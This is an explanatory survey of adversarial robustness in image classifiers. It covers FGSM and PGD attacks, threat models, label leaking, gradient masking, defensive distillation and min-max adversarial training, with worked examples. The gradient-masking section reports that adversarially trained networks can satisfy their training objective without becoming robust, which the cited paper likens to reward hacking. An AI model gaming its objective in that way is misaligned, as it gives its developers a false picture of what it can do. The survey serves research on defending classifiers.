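# Adversarial robustness in image classifiers: defences from adversarial training to hypersphere embedding

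## What an adversarial example is and how defences are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from pictures that people have labelled. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hard-to-see changes to photographs, and AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, classified every altered picture in a random sample as an ostrich.

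Random noise harms a classifier much less than carefully chosen changes do. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, using noise about sixteen times as large as the chosen changes. The chosen changes reduced accuracy to 0% on the networks they were made for, while accuracy under the noise was still 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. The direction of a change matters at least as much as its size, and an attacker can work out a harmful direction from the network itself.

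Researchers have developed two main kinds of defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training pictures again at each step and teaches the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. The second kind changes the training objective so that the numbers a network computes internally fall into separate groups, one for each class. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combines the two. Both work on quantities inside the classifier, so it helps to follow one picture through it first.

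### From pixels to a loss

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Most of the results on defences concern CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 images reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The other standard dataset, ImageNet, is a much larger collection of photographs with far more classes.

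The network passes the 3,072 numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The layers before the last one reduce them to a feature vector z, which typically holds several hundred numbers. The last layer is linear. For each class, it has a list of weights and one extra number, the bias. It multiplies each entry of z by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. This gives one raw score per class, called a logit. With the weights stacked in a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, the logits are Wz + b.

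Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that there are three classes and that z has only two entries. For a certain picture of a cat, z = (2, 1). Cat has the weights (1, 0.5) and a bias of 0, so its logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes. For cat this gives

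e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^2.0 + e^−1.0) = 12.18 / 19.94 = 0.61.

The table shows all three classes. Its last two columns are for the same picture after an attacker has changed it so that z becomes (1.4, 1.8).

| Class | Weights | Bias | Logit, original | Probability, original | Logit, altered | Probability, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| dog | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
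| truck | (−1, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.04 |

The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, so its output changes from cat to dog. The attacker has moved z across the line where cat and dog have equal scores, without changing anything in the last layer.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the network is on a picture. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. For the original picture the loss is −ln 0.61 = 0.49, and for the altered one it is −ln 0.43 = 0.84. The loss is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

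### Two gradients of the same loss

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in a set. Each slope is how fast the loss rises when that number rises a little and the others stay fixed. The numbers can be the network's weights or the picture's pixel values. Backpropagation computes the gradient in both cases by working backwards from the loss through the layers, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it does so efficiently for the picture too.

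Ordinary training changes the weights and keeps the picture fixed. In the example, the slopes of the loss for the two cat weights are (0.61 − 1) × 2 = −0.78 and (0.61 − 1) × 1 = −0.39. Both are negative, so the training step raises both weights slightly to lower the loss. The classifier uses the same weights for every picture, so each step uses the average gradient over a batch of pictures.

An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image in the direction that increases the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value. Pang and colleagues write this gradient as a sum over the wrong classes, with its sign reversed. Each term is the gradient of the gap between the true class's logit and the wrong class's logit, multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. In the example, the gap between cat and dog has a weight of 0.37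 and the gap between cat and truck only 0.02, so a step along the gradient goes almost entirely into lowering the cat logit relative to the dog logit. The slopes of the loss with respect to the features are −0.22 for the first entry of z and +0.19 for the second. The loss therefore rises as the first entry falls and the second rises, which is how z moved in the table.

### What the attacker may do

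A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, meaning a statement of the limits on the attacker. An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide these limits into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a threat model is needed even outside security, because without one no experiment could properly refute a claim of robustness.

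An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The difference matters for some applications, such as malware detection, where the detector's maker worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless but may not care about the reverse.

The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights.

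An attacker who cannot compute gradients on the target network can still send it many queries and search by trial and error. The attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the target, because many of them transfer from one network to another. *CARD* (2026), which describes a method for passing robustness from a large network to a smaller one, reports results both for white-box attacks and for adversarial examples built on independently trained networks.

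Few real attackers have white-box access, but Carlini and colleagues base testing on it because, as cryptographers have long accepted, a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret. A system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the converse does not hold.

For pictures, an attacker's capability nearly always means how large a change they can make. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written epsilon, and the size of a change is commonly measured in one of two ways. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared changes.

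The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which lets every colour value in the picture change independently by up to about 3% of the brightness range. A red value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not treat two pictures differently if every difference between them is smaller than that. The usual budget is eight times that size. Papers write the budget on different scales. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses epsilon = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, while Pang and colleagues use 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1.

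If the attacker shifts all 3,072 values in a picture by the full 8/255, the l2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is the most the l-infinity budget allows. For comparison, the l2 distance from an entirely black picture to an entirely white one is √3,072, or about 55.4.

An l2 budget permits different changes from an l-infinity budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, sets the l2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker could use all of it to move one colour value by 127 levels out of 255, which the l-infinity budget forbids. Spread evenly over the picture, the same 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3 levels per value. A network can thus do well under one norm and poorly under the other, so a robustness figure must be reported with both the norm and the budget. For ImageNet, *RobustBench* uses an l-infinity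 budget of 4/255.

The budget has to be small enough that the true class stays the same. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could get right. But a small budget covers only some of what an attacker might do. Shifting a picture sideways by a single pixel changes many colour values by far more than 8/255, and hardly anyone would notice. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats well. They defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A classifier that passes may still fail under those conditions.

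### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. The budget also permits no change at all, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

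Judging a defence requires both clean and robust accuracy. An attack cannot change the output of a classifier that labels every image "cat", but only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are cats, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. How much clean accuracy is worth giving up for robustness depends on the use. Carlini and colleagues observe that where attacks are rare and a successful one does little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

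Robust accuracy is defined over every change within the budget, but nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

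Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network and then attacked it in several ways, each with a budget of 8/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns the image to the permitted range after each one.

| Attack | Where the attacker computed the gradients | Accuracy |
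|---|---|---|
| none | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained only on unaltered pictures | 86.0% |

All six rows describe the same network. Testing it with only the last attack would have given a robust accuracy of 86%, almost equal to the clean accuracy. The best estimate is the lowest figure, 45.8%, and the true value may be lower.

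Different attacks also succeed on different pictures. Suppose one attack fools the network on pictures 1 and 2 of a set of four, and another fools it on pictures 2 and 3. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 25% under the two combined, because only picture 4 survives both. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the combined figure, which counts a picture as safe only if no attack succeeds on it. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has been the standard test since 2020, follows the same rule.

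Other methods bound robust accuracy from below. They produce a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the answer on a given picture. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the accuracy measured under attack. Croce and colleagues use only attacks for their ranking, and they report that the certified figure is often far too low, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind.

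One defence that Croce and colleagues retested shows how far an upper bound on robust accuracy can fall. Its developers had reported 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Most of the attacks in AutoAttack follow gradients, but Square Attack searches at random without using them, and it lowered the accuracy by more than ten percentage points after the gradient attacks had finished. That was suspicious, since an attacker who can use gradients ought to do better than one who cannot. Carlini and colleagues regard such a reversal as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from thirty random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

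## First attacks and first adversarial training, 2013 to 2017

In 2013 two research groups, one studying malware detectors and the other image classifiers, independently showed that an attacker can use a classifier's gradient to alter an input so that the classifier mislabels it.

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious. These programs computed a score from how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The attack used gradient descent to lower the score while limiting how far the counts could move from those of the original file. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got malware past a linear classifier set to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. An attacker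 who did not know the classifier's weights did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real classifier.

Neural networks seemed much safer in the same experiment because their score was almost flat in places. The gradient there was close to zero, so the descent stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attack, which pulled the file towards known harmless files, and many more of the attacks succeeded. The first version had missed adversarial examples because the gradient was so small, an early case of what researchers later called gradient masking.

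Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a chosen wrong class. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for that class, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. They also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made for one network can fool another, even one trained on different pictures. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, trained networks on each half, and tested every network on examples made for the others. Networks trained on one half misclassified 5% to 8% of the examples made for networks trained on the other, against 2% to 3% of pictures with random noise of the same size. When the researchers increased the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused errors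 on under 3% of pictures.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, even though there are pockets near almost every picture, just as there are rational numbers near every real number. This did not explain why different networks should have pockets in the same places.

### The linearity argument and the fast gradient sign method

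Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score shifts by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change to its input. Under an l-infinity budget, each change may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Every input then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

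ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01, the l1 norm of the weights is 30.72, and a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of 30.72 × 0.0314 = 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003 on average. In the cat picture of the previous section, cat led dog by 0.5, so lowering the cat logit by 0.96 would be enough to change the class. If an attacker picked the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be only about 0.017 if all the weights had the same absolute size.

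A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough, since designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. For a small change η, the loss J is roughly

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This has the same form as the linear score, with g in place of w. The change that raises the approximate loss most is therefore

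η = ε × sign(g).

FGSM takes this single step, so it needs only one gradient computation, whereas the L-BFGS search needs many. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised the error of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4%. People can still read the digits after changes this large because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper.

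The argument also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier, a perturbation direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by comparing the wrong answers of different models. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear, chose the same wrong class as the maxout network in only 54.3% of such cases.

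Later evidence for the linear explanation is mixed. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where the pieces meet along a line through the input space. Pictures and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the logit of the attacker's target class rose almost in a straight line from a picture to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight, and the attack can work without the network being exactly linear. *Towards Explaining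 Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also reviews a different explanation, in which networks rely on features that predict the class but are not robust.

### Training on one-step attacks

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it, and mixed it into the training set. A small MNIST network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. But generating the examples with L-BFGS was too slow for large experiments.

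FGSM made it cheap to attack the current network afresh at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses:

0.5 × J(x, y) + 0.5 × J(x + ε·sign(g), y).

The first term is the loss on the clean image x with true class y, and the second is the loss on the FGSM version of x. Each training step updates the weights to lower both terms. The table gives the error rates of their maxout networks on MNIST.

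| Test pictures | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| clean, 240 units per layer | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| clean, 1,600 units per layer | 1.14% | 0.78% |
| FGSM, budget 0.25 | 89.4% | 17.9% |

Training on random noise of the same size did not help, as the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. The adversarially trained network remained overconfident when it misclassified adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

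FGSM examples made on the undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly higher than the 17.9% from examples made on the trained network itself. As with Square Attack in the previous section, the attack that should have been weaker caused more errors. This can be a sign of gradient masking, so the result deserved more attention than it got.

### Label leaking

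Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on batches in which half of the pictures were adversarial. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the attack apparently helped the classifier, which correctly classified 76.6% of clean pictures but 88.7% of pictures attacked with a budget of 8/255.

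Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true class to compute the gradient, and it alters the picture in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to recognise the alteration and infer the class from it. They recommended attacks that do not use the true class, and chose one that takes a single step towards the class the network rates least likely. With this attack used for both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean pictures and 73.4% on pictures attacked at 8/255, so it was no longer higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. They also found label leaking in the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, but on only 79 of 10,000 test pictures, too few for anyone to have noticed.

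This explanation of label leaking may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels, and suggests another possible cause: after one-step training, a step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Fixing the leak left the network vulnerable to iterative attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked it with many small steps towards the least likely class, its accuracy at 8/255 fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. They also tried training on iterative attacks, but saw no benefit and guessed that much larger models might be necessary. They were somewhat reassured that iterative examples transferred poorly between networks, which suggested that an attacker without access to the weights would struggle.

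### Gradient masking

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested that suggestion on the adversarially trained Inception v3 and found it wrong. The table gives error rates for a perturbation budget of 16/256. The one-step and two-step attacks aim at the least likely class.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.0% | 22.0% |
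| one step, the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| one step, gradient of another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| two steps, own gradients | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| random step, then one step along own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The defended network appears almost unharmed by the attack used in training. Adversarial examples generated on an undefended network cause more errors, and adding a random first step to the attack more than doubles the error rate. The random step uses half the perturbation budget, and the attacker computes the gradient only after taking it. This attack is more effective against the defended network than two gradient steps, so a random direction is a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

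Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which is to lower the loss on whatever pictures the one-step attack produces. A network can do this either by becoming robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much, or by curving its loss surface sharply around each picture, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction and the attack produces weak examples. The objective does not distinguish between the two. The paper likens the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

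Their measurements fit this account. One step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were longer on average, at 0.17 against 0.10 for the ordinary network, but they pointed in the wrong direction for increasing the loss. This differed from the flat regions that Biggio and colleagues met, where the gradients had shrunk.

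To address this, Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training attacks from other networks with fixed weights, so that the network being trained cannot weaken them. The highest error under any of their transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while error on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. Against an attacker with full access who used either the random first step or many steps, the new networks did about as badly as the old one.

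Adding the random step to the training attack was not enough either. An MNIST network trained that way kept over 90% accuracy under the same attack but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD, the multi-step attack that soon replaced FGSM in training. Later papers returned to one-step training with extra safeguards, such as the penalties in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020).

### Defensive distillation and the logit-margin loss

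In 2015 Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, a defence that uses no adversarial examples. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes it as training two networks in turn. In both, the developer divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The first network learns from the ordinary labels at a high temperature. The second has the same architecture and learns, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The developer then discards the first network and sets T back to 1 to use the second. The softer labels were meant to prevent overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

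In early tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, according to Carlini and Wagner. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also withstood FGSM.

The protection came from the size of the logits. Suppose T is 100 and the second network must reproduce the earlier probabilities for the cat picture, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02. Since the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network must learn logits of 250, 200 and −100 instead of 2.5, 2.0 and −1.0. When T goes back to 1, the logits stay large, and the probability of dog drops from 0.37 to e^−50, or about 2 × 10^−22. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss includes the gradient of the gap between the cat and dog logits, multiplied by this probability. The gap's gradient is now a hundred times as large, but this offsets almost none of the drop in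 probability, so an attack that takes steps in proportion to the loss gradient barely changes the image. If cat led by 110 instead of 50, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round the probability of dog to exactly zero, and an attack could not use even the sign of the gradient.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid the effect by shrinking the logits again before the softmax. With this and two other minor changes, a standard attack made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST images as the attacker's chosen wrong class, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

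In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner removed the softmax from the attack altogether. Let Z_i be the logit of class i and t the class that the attacker wants. Their loss is

f(x) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i − Z_t, −κ ).

The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. For the distilled cat picture with dog as the target, it is 250 − 200 = 50. Its slope is the difference between the slopes of the two logits and is not multiplied by a tiny probability. The attacker minimises f and the size of the change together, searching for the balance between them that gives the smallest successful change. The constant κ sets how far the target must lead before the loss stops falling, and at κ = 0 the target only has to tie.

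Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible attack losses on an ordinary MNIST network. Two of them measured how far the strongest other class led the target, one in probabilities and the other in logits. With randomly chosen targets, the attack succeeded on 44% of pictures using probabilities and 100% using logits. With the hardest target for each picture, the figures were 18% and 100%. The softmax can therefore cause an attack to miss adversarial examples even on a network that has not been distilled.

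The new attacks succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested. Carlini and Wagner also raised the confidence parameter κ to make examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence. These examples fooled the distilled network too, so an attacker could defeat distillation without using the distilled network's gradients.

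## Training against multi-step attacks, 2017 to 2018

By 2017, adversarially trained networks could withstand the attack used in their training but failed against stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues first defined what a robust network would have to achieve against every permitted change to an image, then looked for a training method that came close to achieving it.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that any permitted change can cause:

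min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its true class and L for the loss. The change to the image is δ, and S is the set of all changes within the budget. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation problem, and the developer tries to solve the outer minimisation problem. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

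A low value of this objective would guarantee robustness against all permitted attacks, including those not yet invented. If the cross-entropy loss on a picture is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the classifier gives the true class a probability above one half and so gets the picture right. If the maximum loss over δ is below ln 2, then no permitted change can make the classifier err on that picture.

Nobody can compute the maximum loss within the perturbation budget exactly. One-step training used FGSM to estimate it, so the developer could see a low loss even when other images within the budget produced a much higher one.

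### PGD and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner problem. Each step computes

x_new = Π( x_old + α × sign(g) ),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at x_old, α is the step size, and Π (the projection) moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. Using only the sign of the gradient makes the step size easier to choose, because every colour value whose slope is not zero then moves by exactly α.

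With the settings for CIFAR-10, training runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training pictures and their true classes.
2. Add a random change of at most 8/255 to each colour value.
3. Keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the changed pictures.
4. Move each colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Return any value that is now more than 8/255 from its original to the nearest limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
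6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the pictures have had seven gradient steps.
7. Keep the attacked pictures fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower it.
8. Go on to the next batch.

The clean pictures serve only as starting points for the attack, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had averaged the clean and adversarial losses. One random start per picture is enough, because the picture gets a new one each time it is reused in training.

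A colour value of 100/255, for example, has limits of 92/255 and 108/255. Suppose the random start puts it at 103/255 and the slopes have the signs in the table, which gives all values in units of 1/255.

| Step | Sign of the slope | After the move | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 103 |
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | + | 110 | 108 |
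| 5 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 6 | + | 108 | 108 |
| 7 | + | 110 | 108 |

The sign changes at step 5 because the other 3,071 values have also changed, and the loss now rises when this value falls. FGSM cannot make this correction because it calculates the slope only once, at 100, and moves the value straight to 92 or 108. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so a value that starts at 92 can reach at most 106. With the 20-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used for their hardest CIFAR-10 test, it can reach 108.

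### How good is the inner search?

The loss of a neural network has many local maxima, points where every small move lowers the loss although higher points may exist elsewhere. PGD stops at one of these. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on the same pictures from many random starts. In sets of 20 runs, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off at similar values. They then ran it from 100,000 starts on each of a handful of pictures, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The final losses were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

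The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as one would expect two random points within the budget to be, and the angles between the changes were close to 90 degrees. There were thus many different adversarial images that were about equally effective. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much more effective images than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

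They conceded that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. Agreement between runs of one attack is also limited evidence, because gradient masking may make the attack fail in the same way from every starting point. Other kinds of attack had to provide the rest.

### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 7 of the training loop treats the attacked picture as fixed. But which picture has the highest loss depends on the weights and may change when they are updated, so it is not obvious that lowering the loss on the old picture lowers the maximum loss.

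Mądry and colleagues justified the step with a theorem that Danskin published in 1967. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on one picture. If the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

gradient of φ(θ) = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed.

A small change to the weights slightly shifts the worst-case image. Because the loss is already as high as the perturbation budget allows, this shift doesn't affect the loss to a first approximation, and only the direct effect of the weights remains. The developer can therefore find the worst-case image first and then train on it like any other image.

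Real networks do not meet the conditions. Many of their units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero where the slope is undefined. Mądry and colleagues argued that training would practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local maxima, which is a more serious problem. They answered that the theorem still holds for an attacker confined to a region where the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least makes progress against that attacker. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the search ends far from the maximum, and notes that people stop the search early in practice.

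Ties between worst pictures cause a further problem, which was discovered only several years later. Mądry and colleagues had derived from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which the step raises that loss, however small the step is. To see how this can happen, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and an attacker has two permitted changes, A and B. The loss is 1 + 2u + v under A and 1 − u + v under B, so the two changes are equally bad at u = v = 0.

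| Update | New (u, v) | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| against the gradient for A, (2, 1) | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| against a mix of both gradients, (0, 1) | (0, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on attack A alone greatly reduces the loss on A but increases the loss on B. Combining one third of the gradient for A with two thirds of the gradient for B lowers both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises the argument and explains that the best update depends on all the maximisers. The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, and wrongly assumes that it must then fall in the opposite direction. When two attacks tie for the highest loss, the worst-case loss can rise in both directions.

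Near-ties may be common, since PGD had found many distant maxima with almost the same loss. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update that takes several adversarial examples into account, but it has not replaced the original method. On CIFAR-10, it made robustness rise faster early in training in networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a rescaling of a layer's values across each batch). Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and the researchers write that current theory cannot explain why. The case for PGD training therefore rests mainly on experiments, in which the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training and the trained networks did well in tests.

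### Larger networks and the first results

Kurakin and colleagues had guessed that training on iterative attacks might need much larger networks, and Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of size. On MNIST they began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling it. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave every picture the same class. Keeping every permitted version of each picture on the correct side of the boundary requires a more complicated boundary than separating only the original pictures, and a small network cannot represent it.

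On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide.

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | clean pictures | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| standard | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| standard | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| wide | clean pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
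| wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM examples showed label leaking, and PGD fooled them on every test image. Only PGD training gave robustness to PGD. On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points but clean accuracy by 7.9, so the wider network mainly reduced the clean accuracy lost to robust training.

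Results on MNIST were much better. With a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, the network had 98.8% clean accuracy. It classified 93.2% of pictures correctly under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% when the attacker took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. An ordinary network of the same design had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM.

Part of this success is peculiar to MNIST. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer had become a threshold that sets faint pixels to zero, so small changes to the blank background have no effect. Colour photographs have no such clean division between digit and background. The threshold was also only part of the defence, because when the researchers built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on the entire test set.

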